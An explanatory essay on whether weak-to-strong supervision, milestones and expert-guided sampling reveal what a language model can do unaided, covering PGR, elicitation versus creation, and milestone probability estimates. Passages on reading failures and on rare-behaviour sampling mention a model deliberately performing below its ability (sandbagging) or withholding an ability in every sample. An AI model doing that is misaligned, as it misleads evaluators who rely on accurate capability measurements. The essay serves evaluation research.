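# Whether weak supervision and task decomposition show what an AI model can do unaided

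## What counts as help, and what "unaided" means

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to answer questions, write code or carry out long jobs with software tools, and then they test it. In this further training, a person or another program helps by marking the model's answers, though the marker may be less able than the model. In testing, an evaluator may help by cutting a hard task into steps or putting part of the solution into the prompt (the text that the model receives). Developers and evaluators give this help because nobody can mark some tasks reliably, and because evaluators cannot separate a near miss from a hopeless failure when every model scores zero on a test. It is unclear whether reducing the help and scoring the model again measures what the model can do alone. The same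 procedure could also leave the model dependent on support in a way that becomes apparent only in use.

An OpenAI experiment shows why it is hard to say what a model can do unaided. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on the answers, mistakes included, of a much weaker model roughly on a level with the early system GPT-2. GPT-4 then answered test questions without the small model. On language tasks, it typically covered about half the distance between the small model's score and the score GPT-4 reached after training on correct answers. Neither of GPT-4's scores clearly shows what it can do unaided, because the mistakes in the training data may have lowered the first, and GPT-4 reached the second only after training on correct answers.

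### Help in training and help at run time

Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training for a specific purpose. The developer supplies questions with labels, which are answers treated as correct whether or not they are, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of being given answers. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. When people do the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Burns and colleagues describe as the main way of steering models at the time.

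The supervisor is the person, automatic checker or other model that supplies the labels or scores. A weak supervisor is less capable than the model it trains, which is called the strong student. Researchers are interested in weak supervisors because people may have to train models whose work they can't reliably judge. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human ratings would still have to steer the model, even though no human reader could reliably say whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

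Task decomposition means cutting a task into smaller ones. People can use it for supervision, since someone who cannot judge a long proof as a whole may be able to judge each line. Evaluators can also use it for testing, scoring the steps separately as milestones and often preparing the starting state for each. For example, if the task is to break into a practice computer and the model fails to find the password at one step, the evaluator gives it the password so it can try the next step. This is a sensible way to learn more from a failed attempt, but giving the model the password counts as help.

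So help can reach a model while it trains, while it does the task (at run time), at both times or at neither.

| | No help at run time | Help at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **No help in training** | The model attempts the whole task as it stands | The evaluator gives an existing model hints, or starts it from prepared states |
| **Help in training** | A weak supervisor labels the training examples, and the student then answers alone | The model trains with hints or on separate steps, and gets the same support in the test |

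An evaluator can measure the effect of a hint by deleting it from the prompt and running the same model again, but measuring the effect of training requires a second copy of the model that never had that training. This is why weak-to-strong experiments, which belong in the lower left cell, are easy to misread. They test the student without its supervisor, so a good score doesn't depend on the supervisor being present. But training has changed the student, and it is still unclear whether the labels brought out an existing ability (elicitation) or built a new one (creation). Milestones and hints in a test belong in the right-hand column because they leave the weights unchanged and are still present when the evaluator takes the score.

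In the top row, "no help in training" can only mean that nobody aimed help at the task in question, because every language model has learned from text that people wrote. Burns and colleagues list this as a weakness of their own set-up, since the general text used in the first stage of training already contains implicit human supervision, which may make abilities artificially easy to bring out.

### The same design in research on human learning

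Teaching people with guidance and then testing them without it is a much older design than any language model. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) described a tutor helping children build a wooden pyramid, and used the word "scaffolding" for help that lets a child do what is "beyond his unassisted efforts". In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) argues that such help must fade as the learner improves. Where it never fades, he credits the achievement to the person and the support together. He also notes that the psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that children who do equally well alone can differ in what they manage with help. Vygotsky thought the level they reached with help was more useful for teaching. An aided score may therefore be a good measure of something other than unaided ability.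 The experimental evidence for scaffolding is weaker than its fame suggests. A 1978 experiment by David Wood and two colleagues found that children worked far better on their own after being taught by a tutor who gave more help after each failure and less after each success. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *What it takes to tutor* and did not find this advantage. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* reports that the repetition had 285 children and the original had 32.

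Research on motor skills has a similar worry about dependence, called the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice, but that learners come to rely on it and do worse once it stops. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, therefore separate performance during practice from learning, which they measure later, without feedback. In their first experiment, students tried to move a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds. Those who heard their time after every trial made smaller errors in practice than those who heard it after every third. Two days later, without feedback, the order tended to reverse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schmidt and Shapiro still interpreted their experiments as a whole as support for the hypothesis. McKay, Hussien and colleagues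 (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers and found no significant effect of reduced feedback at any time point, though most of the studies were too small to detect one. Researchers can use the same kind of test on language models, but they can hardly assume the result, so they have to measure whether generous help makes a model dependent.

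### The share of the gap that a student recovers

For help in training, Burns and colleagues built a measure out of three training runs. They train a small model on correct labels, which gives the supervisor's score. They train the strong model on labels that the small model produced, which gives the student's score. Then they train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

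PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 85, the student has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 1 if the student does as well with weak labels as it would with correct ones, 0 if it only matches its supervisor, and negative if it scores below its supervisor.

PGR is a ratio, and both ends of the gap can change, so it does not measure the student's ability directly. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same strong model on science questions under two different supervisors. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases. Under the better supervisor, which scored 83.8%, the student reached 88.1%, for a PGR of about 0.45. Under the poorer one, which scored 64.7%, the student reached 77.9%, for a slightly higher PGR of 0.46, even though its score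 was ten points lower than the other student's. PGR can also be negative in practice. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions with the poorer supervisor, three of the training recipes that Lang and colleagues compared left the student scoring below its supervisor.

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after one particular round of fine-tuning on one set of correct labels, so it may not capture "everything the strong model knows", which Burns and colleagues say it should intuitively correspond to. If a better round of training had raised the ceiling in the example from 85 to 95, the PGR would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.43 with no change in the student. The ceiling also can't be measured unless somebody has the correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have them for the tasks that make weak supervision interesting, which are those that no human can mark.

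### Overrating and underrating

Unaided capability is how often a model completes a stated task with no help beyond the task itself and stated tools, time and budget. The aided score is its success rate with the help still there. Suppose Model A and Model B both score 80% on a set of problems with hints in the prompt. In a withdrawal test, the evaluator deletes the hints and runs both models again. Model A now scores 75% and Model B 20%. Treating the original 80% as unaided capability would therefore overrate Model A by only 5 points, but Model B by 60. A drop like Model B's is called dependence when the aided score gave no sign of it. Pea mentions the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. Testing the horse on more sums with its owner present would not have exposed the mistake.

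An evaluator can just as easily underrate a model. Suppose Model B scored 20% under a tight limit on how much text it could write, ran out on most of the problems, and scores 70% without hints when the limit is doubled. An evaluator who recorded 20% as its ability underrated it by 50 points. In this case, Model B could already solve most of the problems, and the hints mainly reduced the work it had to do. An evaluator can also underrate a model because of the labels it was trained on. The student in the PGR example scores 75 without help, but a copy of the same model scored 85 after training on better labels, so 75 underestimates what the model could be trained to do.

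Whether it is worse to overrate or underrate a model depends on the decision being made. A firm that wants to let a model handle its accounts unsupervised has most to fear from overrating it, while someone judging whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has most to fear from underrating it. A withdrawal test guards fairly well against overrating but much less well against underrating, because a low score without help has several possible causes.

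### Reading a failure, and stating a baseline

If a model solves a problem given only the problem and its tools, that is good evidence that it can solve the problem unaided. The result can still mislead if the marking script is faulty, the model saw the solution in training, or the model was lucky. Luck can account for many correct answers on some tests. For example, Burns and colleagues turned their 22 language datasets into two-way choices with roughly balanced answers, so random guessing would score about 50%.

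Failure is much harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, or the prompt may have cut off the last line of the instructions. The model may have written a plan for a human to carry out, as an assistant often should, when the evaluator wanted the finished work. The budget may have run out two steps from the end. Or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or deliberately performed below its ability (sandbagging). All of these produce the same score of zero. An evaluator can tell them apart by reading the record of the run and changing one thing at a time, such as repairing the prompt, doubling the budget or training away the refusal. If the score jumps, the zero did not measure inability. If no change raises it, inability becomes the more likely explanation, though never a certain one, since someone else may know a technique that the evaluator did not try.

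This is awkward because an evaluator who repairs things is also helping. One workable rule is to ask whether the added text could precede every task in the test. Today's date, an explanation of the tools and the remaining budget all could, so they count as part of the baseline. "Try substituting x = 2y" fits only one problem, so it is a hint. Some advice falls in between, such as an instruction to check every step, which will correct careless answers on short problems but use up the budget on long ones. Evaluators who adjust prompts until the model passes a given set of tasks have fitted the prompts to those tasks, so they should adjust prompts on one set and score the model on another.

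"Unaided" has to allow for some tools and resources. Pea remarks that for many activities that involve computers it is meaningless to ask whether people could do them without the machine, and few would call an accountant dependent for using a spreadsheet. The same applies to a model that uses a command line or a harness (the software around it that supplies tools and memory). The harness alone can change a score. The evaluator should therefore report which tools, how much time, how much text and how many attempts the model had. The number of attempts alone can turn a poor result into a good one. If Model B solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Whether that 67% is unaided depends on who picks out the correct attempt. If the model does so with its own checks, 67% is its unaided success rate with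 five attempts. If the evaluator does so with the answer key, the model has had help that nobody could give it on a problem whose answer is unknown.

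## Theory: how a student can surpass a weaker supervisor

GPT-4 outscored the small model that had labelled its training data, although the training rewarded only agreement with those labels. A perfect imitator would have copied all the small model's answers, including its mistakes, and got the same score. A student that scores higher has therefore imitated its supervisor imperfectly, reproducing a larger share of the supervisor's correct answers than of its mistakes.

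It is less surprising that a student can surpass its supervisor if the student already represents the task. Suppose a weak supervisor sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets 30% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, but the rule "is the reviewer pleased?" fits 70% of the labels. A model that already tracks whether a writer is pleased can find that rule quickly, because it only needs the labels to identify which of the many things it tracks the developer wants. But if the supervisor makes the same number of mistakes by calling every long review favourable, the student can learn that rule just as easily.

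### Weak labels as a pointer to a concept

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, turned this idea into a statistical model. They treat a language model as a mixture of K ways of answering, which they call concepts. Given a question x, the model picks concept k with probability αₖ and then answers as that concept would:

p(answer | x) = α₁ p₁(answer | x) + … + α_K p_K(answer | x)

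The developer wants only one of these concepts, and the supervisor uses the right one but carries it out badly. In the running example, the developer wants a model that talks like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the supervisor, a small model called Falcon-7B, answered in pirate talk but named John Wayne. The strong model knows the right answer, Paul Newman, but has no indication that the developer wants pirate talk.

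Plain training on the weak labels passes on the mistakes along with the voice. In the model of Somerstep and colleagues, a number η sets how strongly training holds the student to its starting point, and the student's expected squared error is at least

(1/(1+η))² × (supervisor's bias)² + (η/(1+η))² × (untrained model's bias)²

plus a further term that is never negative. At η = 0 the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias, and at very large η it stays as it was. At η = 1 a quarter of each squared bias remains. No setting gets rid of both.

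In their remedy, refinement, the developer puts some weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt, has it answer the other training questions, and trains it on those new answers. The examples shift the model towards the pirate concept, but the facts come from the model itself, and GPT-3.5 now named Newman in a pirate's voice. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the weight on wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, though more slowly when the supervisor is worse. They also tried refinement on GPT-4o-mini with Llama 2 7B as supervisor, using GPT-4o to mark the answers out of ten. On a small set of factual questions, refinement scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style. A variant of plain weak training, which passes the labels through an intermediate model, scored 3.79 for content and 8.42 for style.

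The proof assumes that the supervisor's bias never resembles one of the wrong concepts, so enough examples always single out the right one. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) point out that without this assumption, a strong model cannot know how its supervisor errs. It therefore keeps some weight on wrong concepts, and the refined labels stay biased however many the developer collects. An idealised procedure avoids this by estimating the concepts separately from the strong model's answers and from the weak labels, then matching the two sets. It requires the concepts to be statistically distinguishable, and Somerstep and colleagues concede that it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Both papers also assume that the strong model contains the wanted concept, but an evaluator is trying to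 find out whether it does.

### What the student gains by disagreeing

Plain training on weak labels does better in Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student has a fixed representation from its earlier training, meaning that it turns each question into a list of numbers in a way that fine-tuning leaves alone. Fine-tuning only chooses a function that turns those numbers into an answer, and it chooses from a limited class of functions. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of answers, and they make three further assumptions. The class is convex, so that a weighted average of any two functions in it is also in it (this holds when fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer). It contains the true function. And training finds the function in the class that lies closest to the supervisor's.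 Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − student's disagreement with the supervisor

They call the disagreement the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student disagrees with it by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. (These are squared errors, so 0.30 does not mean that 30% of the answers are wrong.)

The proof is geometric. It treats every function as a point and the student's class as a solid region with no dents. The true function lies inside the region, but the supervisor's may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student could not have been at the nearest point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance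 from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

The guaranteed gain therefore comes entirely from the supervisor's errors that the student cannot express. If the supervisor's function lies inside the region, the student reproduces it exactly, so the disagreement and the gain are both zero. The result of Charikar and colleagues therefore does not really contradict the more pessimistic one of Somerstep and colleagues, whose student could copy its supervisor's bias exactly.

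The disagreement is useful in practice because a developer can measure it without correct labels, by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers. It is one of the few quantities available for tasks that no human can mark. In the example, a measured disagreement of 0.12 would guarantee an improvement of at least 0.12 even if nobody knew that the supervisor's error was 0.30. But the developer would still not know how good the student is. When there are several supervisors, Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the smallest difference between its error and the disagreement, which again requires correct labels.

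The developer also has to trust the assumptions, because disagreement can come from the student's own mistakes. A student whose training broke down and which answers at random will disagree with its supervisor a great deal. If a supervisor makes no errors and the student still disagrees with it by 0.12, the inequality would put the student's error at −0.12, which is impossible for an average of squares. The inequality fails here because the truth lies outside the student's class, and all of the disagreement is the student's error.

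A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers this case. If the best function in the class misses the truth by ε, the bound grows by a term proportional to √ε. With ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1 (the theorem does not specify the constant), the bound in the example rises from 0.18 to 0.28. With ε = 0.04 it rises to 0.38, and the student may be worse than its supervisor. A limited supply of labels adds terms that shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving those terms takes sixteen times as many labels. Even so, in their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the disagreement.

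Squared error is an unusual loss for yes-or-no questions. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the inequality to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual one for classification. They also handled non-convex model classes by letting the student be a weighted mixture of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. This brings the theory closer to practice, though developers who fine-tune a whole network usually end up with one model rather than a mixture.

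### Too much training on weak labels

Large networks can express a great many of their supervisors' errors, so the geometry alone gives them little protection. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, dropped the assumptions about the class and asked how far student and supervisor can differ. For classification, with D for the disagreement and C for a positive constant, they prove that

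supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

The disagreement D now limits how far the student's error can fall below the supervisor's or rise above it. The student needs some disagreement to improve on the supervisor, but the training objective is to reduce D, and as D goes to zero the student's error converges on the supervisor's.

They prove a similar pair of bounds for calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. On a yes-or-no task with a disagreement of 0.01, the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most about 0.10. This limit is loose, since the two smallest models in their experiments had calibration errors of only 0.049 and 0.042. The bounds are useful as a warning that a student trained to agree closely with a badly calibrated supervisor will be badly calibrated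 too.

Their advice against overtraining is better supported, because they observed the effect in an experiment. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise larger GPT-2 models in predicting which of two replies people had preferred as more harmless. As the students made more passes through the weak labels, their accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended below the supervisor's 90.95%.

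The reason stopping early should help is clearest in simple networks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) splits the teacher's function into components of increasing complexity. The student imitates the components up to the complexity of the true target, while its finer components barely move from their starting values. It therefore does not learn the teacher's errors in those finer components, even if it has the capacity to express them. A developer without correct labels sees only that the student's disagreement with the teacher is falling, which happens both when the student is learning the task and when it has begun to learn the mistakes. These theories also do not predict what PGR a given language model will reach, so experimenters have to measure it.

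### Had the ability, or acquired it?

In most of these accounts the student starts with an advantage, but work on simpler models shows that a student can surpass its supervisor without having had the ability all along. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a linear regression in which student and teacher have the same capacity and training rule. The student learns from fresh inputs labelled by the teacher. Depending on the number of inputs, it can retain more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise, or the reverse. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when a teacher's error comes mostly from chance variation in its training sample, a student can always improve on the rate at which that error shrinks. Such a student improves by filtering out noise, which does not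 require knowing the task beforehand.

Even a proof about elicitation leaves the line between eliciting an ability and teaching it unclear. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study two-layer networks that must learn one direction in a space of d dimensions. Their strong model already encodes a smaller subspace, of s dimensions, that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. They prove that the model learns the direction from weak supervision with a number of examples that grows as s^1.5, whatever the size of d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, while a learner without the subspace would need at least on the order of 10,000 (ignoring constants and logarithms). If training stops at that point, the model also keeps its ability on other tasks, provided that they occupy enough of the network. Awano and Suzuki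 reasonably call this eliciting latent knowledge, but the model had only part of the ability beforehand, because the proof assumes the subspace and the model learns the direction in training.

Suppose that models C and D both score 20% before training on weak labels and 75% after it. Model C could solve most of the problems from the start but wrote its answers in a format that the marking script rejected. Model D lacked the ability to solve them and learned it from the labels, most of which were right. We cannot tell these two histories apart from the scores, which is the identification problem. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one may look alike to anyone who compares only behaviour, and that accuracy can improve with more data in either case.

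A student can outscore its supervisor and still be worse than it was before training, and an experiment may not include the earlier score that would show this. In their 2024 paper, Somerstep and colleagues object that the original OpenAI experiment compared the student with its supervisor and not with the strong model before it was trained on weak labels. They count weak-to-strong generalization as real only if the student beats that earlier model. In their own tests on mathematical problems, plain training on weak labels often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse.

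*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a finite budget. The paper calls training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. The word "practically" is necessary because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in principle it could produce almost anything.

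Their main tool is a formula for reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If p₀ is the probability of an answer before training, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ p₀ × exp(R/β)

Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time, the rewards for correct and wrong answers are 1 and 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 1% to 60%. Training has only reweighted answers the model could already give, even though the rise in test scores would look like a new ability. If the correct answer had started at one in ten million, the same training would have raised it only to about one in 70,000. Li and Liu conclude that a better score is not sufficient evidence of creation, and that where the candidate answers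 came from matters much more than whether the training used rewards or demonstrations.

They accept that, under this definition, whether a behaviour is accessible depends on the budget. The same improvement can count as creation for an evaluator who allows ten samples and as elicitation for one who allows ten thousand.

### Tests that could separate the two

Li and Liu regard a large number of samples from the untrained model as the central evidence for rare behaviours. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, one hundred independent attempts will include a success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and five hundred with probability 99%. A thousand attempts without a success make it unlikely that the rate is above 0.3%. This works well for problems whose answers are hard to guess, but it is useless for two-way choices such as the OpenAI language tasks, where ten random guesses include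 the right answer 99.9% of the time. Failure in every sample is also ambiguous. Li and Liu describe behaviours behind a barrier, which the model reaches only through a chain of unlikely intermediate steps. Ordinary sampling may never reach the end of such a chain, though a search that keeps promising partial attempts might. A model that withholds an ability on purpose may also withhold it in every sample.

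Another test is to train on very few examples. If ten examples take a model from 20% to 75%, it is hard to believe that the ten examples contained the whole skill. Donoway and colleagues make this precise by measuring how much information a model absorbs in training. A label costs the model −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that label before seeing it, so a toss-up costs one bit. Add up the costs of all n labels as training proceeds, and subtract n times the average cost of a new label to the finished model. The remainder is the excess description length:

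EDL = Σ (cost of label i when the model first meets it) − n × (final cost per label)

In a hypothetical example, models C and D both start at 1 bit per label and finish at 0.2 over 1,000 examples. Model C stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.2, so its total excess over 0.2 is 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. Model D improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its excess averages 0.4 bits per example and totals 400 bits. Model D therefore absorbs fifty times as much as model C, even though both start and finish at the same levels.

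This is probably the best available measure, but it provides no cutoff between elicitation and teaching, and the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues warn that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so a model can learn something new from very few examples. Quick early progress may also just be the model learning the answer format. Awano and Suzuki's strong model falls between elicitation and teaching, since its partial knowledge reduces the number of examples it needs, but not to zero.

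Experimenters could also test for transfer between subjects. Suppose a supervisor labels only algebra problems and the student then improves at geometry as well. The labels contained no geometry, so that part of the improvement must draw on something the student already had. That could be a hidden ability to do geometry, but the student may instead have learned a general habit from the labels, such as checking each line, and applied it to both subjects. The absence of transfer proves even less, because a latent ability can be narrow. Transfer is therefore better as a supplement to the other tests than on its own. To find out how often any of these tests misleads, experimenters need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

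The 75% in these examples measures the trained student, not the model that existed before training. To make a claim about the earlier model, an evaluator needs results from an untrained copy and must state the budget, as in "it solved the problem in 1% of five hundred attempts" or "it reached 75% after ten examples". A model that needed ten examples could not reach 75% unaided, but the second result may still be enough for an evaluator worried about misuse. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with limited resources may be able to draw out a latent ability with little data and computing power, whereas an ability that has to be taught is harder for them to obtain. If the untrained copy fails every test, the evaluator can say that the ability was out of reach at the budgets tried, but not that training created it from nothing.

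## Theory: from success on steps to success on the whole task

Limited budgets are also the reason evaluators cut tasks into steps. Suppose a model completes a long task once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator would need to run the whole task 1,000 times on average to see one success, and few have the budget for that if each run takes hours. Yet a success rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high if the task is a cyberattack and an attacker can run thousands of copies of the model.

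In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around this problem. In the milestone method, the evaluator measures the model's success rate on each step and multiplies the rates. In the expert best-of-N method, an expert steers the model through the task, and the evaluator converts the amount of steering into a probability of unaided success. Both methods raise the question of whether a model's score with help can predict its score without it. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) examined both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

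### The milestone formula

If a task has n milestones, the chance of completing all of them is

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The evaluator estimates each factor by starting the model in a state where the earlier steps are already done and counting how often it completes the next one.

Suppose the task is to find a password on a practice computer, log in with it and copy a protected file, and the model has a 10% chance of success at each step. Its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With 100 runs of each step, the evaluator should see about ten successes per step, which is enough for a rough estimate. If the steps are about equally long, those 300 short runs take about as long as 100 runs of the whole task, which would have about a 90% chance of producing no successes.

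Højmark and colleagues prove that, when the formula's assumptions hold, the product varies no more from one evaluation to the next than the result of the same number of full runs. Their proof comes down to the inequality

(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1

where p₁ to pₙ are the step rates and p is their product. The left side is proportional to the variance of the milestone estimate and the right side to the variance of the estimate from full runs. In the password example the two sides are 27 and 999, so the variance falls by a factor of about 37. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product. The exact formula gives a factor of 34, and the inequality still holds. An evaluator would need about 3,400 full runs for the same precision. Full runs are so inefficient because 90% of them fail at the password and only 1% ever reach the file, so they provide almost no information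 about the last step.

### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the success rates of the steps to get the success rate of the whole task follows a rule of probability. The rule holds even if the steps are not independent, as long as the evaluator measures each rate under the conditions that the earlier steps leave behind. The evaluator makes assumptions when choosing the milestones and preparing the starting states.

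Every milestone has to be necessary, because the product leaves out any route that skips one, and this omission can only make the estimate too low. Suppose the model can also reach the protected file without a password, through a badly configured web page, and does so in 0.4% of full runs. Its true success rate is then about 0.5%, but the product is still 0.1%.

The milestones must also have a fixed order. Suppose a program has two bugs that the model always repairs, and it starts with each one half the time. If the first milestone is to repair bug A before bug B, the model passes it in half of its runs, so the product is 50% even though the model never fails the task. Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords and debugging a large codebase as tasks where a prescribed order is artificial. The estimate is also too low if the evaluator stops a run at the first wrong answer when the model would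 have corrected it later. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the milestone estimates were mostly too low when only the final answer was graded.

Starting each step from a prepared state can make the estimate too high or too low. Phuong and colleagues started each step from a solution written by a person, which may be tidier than anything the model would have produced. Suppose half of the model's successful attempts at step one leave sound work, from which it completes step two 90% of the time, and the other half leave a mess, from which it completes step two 10% of the time. The correct factor for step two is 50%, but an evaluator who starts from the tidy human solution measures 90%. The prepared state may also give away information. For example, giving the model a password reveals that there was a password to find. And if the limits on time and text reset at each step, the model can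 use more of both than it could in one continuous run. These effects all make the estimate too high, but it can also be too low, because the model has to continue from somebody else's files without the notes it would have made for itself.

Højmark and colleagues avoided most of this by starting each later step from states the model had reached in its own successful runs. The idea is close to multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to the internal activity of language models, and explains that the ideal version is unbiased only for the distribution it samples from. The paper's version samples from a fitted approximation to the model's real activity, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.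 The same condition applies to prepared states. Using the model's own states satisfies it better, but requires some successes to start from. If only three of 100 runs pass the first step, everything the evaluator learns about the second step depends on those three runs.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the Residual* that a model's valid solution to one stage may be incompatible with a later checkpoint built from a reference solution. For example, if the model stores its data in one format and the next checkpoint requires another, the product of the stage success rates combines steps that could never occur in the same run.

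### Comparing the product with whole runs

If whole runs succeed often enough to measure, the evaluator can check the product against them. Peng and colleagues give the example of a model that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time. The product predicts that it will complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of full runs. A result of 41% is therefore no evidence that long tasks pose any special difficulty, since the model simply had four chances to fail. If only 10% of full runs succeed, there is a shortfall to explain. Peng and colleagues measure it as

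log(predicted rate / observed rate)

which here is log(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. They call this the horizon residual. It does not identify the cause, which might be damage from earlier edits, a distracting record of past work or a failure to recover from a mistake. A negative residual means that the full runs did better than the prediction, perhaps because the model used feedback or recovered from errors that the step tests counted as final.

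To estimate how often a model completes whole tasks, an evaluator should multiply the success rates of the steps within each task, then average across tasks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success at each of the two steps of task X and a 10% chance at each of the two steps of task Y. Averaging across tasks first gives 50% for each step, which suggests a 25% success rate on whole tasks. The actual average is (81% + 1%)/2, or 41%.

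The same arithmetic complicates a simpler theory that does not require an evaluator to choose milestones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success rate, so a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Ord tested this on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. The theory therefore predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that the model reached 80% on 15-minute tasks. Ord took the fairly good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, all of which have to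 succeed.

Ord noted in a footnote that the theory could be right about each task but seem wrong when tasks are taken together. Suppose each step of tasks X and Y takes an hour. Average success falls from 50% after one hour to 41% after two, so failure appears to become less likely over time, even though the chance of failure is constant within each task. In 2026 Ord came to think that failure rates probably do decline during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that a curve of success against task length cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

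Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two one-hour runs of the same task both succeed equals the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds. In the example, both chances are 41%. The long run should do better than the pair if failure becomes less likely as the work goes on, and worse if it becomes more likely. In METR's public data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. An earlier release gave evidence of a rising rate for five leading models, but in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method assumes that runs of the same task are independent of each other, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. The second assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, because no task in it comes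 in two lengths.

### Converting an expert's help into a probability

If the model fails every test of one step, that step's measured rate is zero and so is the simple product. Expert best-of-N is meant for such cases. Each time the model has to act, it writes N possible continuations. The evaluator ranks them by the probability that the model assigned to each, and an expert reads down the list and chooses the first that seems to make progress. Choosing the i-th continuation costs

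log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

and multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picks the first, third and second continuations over three steps, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1/144, at a cost of about 7.2 bits.

An item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, as a label does in excess description length. Phuong and colleagues needed a probability for each place on the list, and they used 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which are convenient because they decrease and add up to 1. These values are the same for every model and every step, so they don't measure how often a given model makes progress at a given step.

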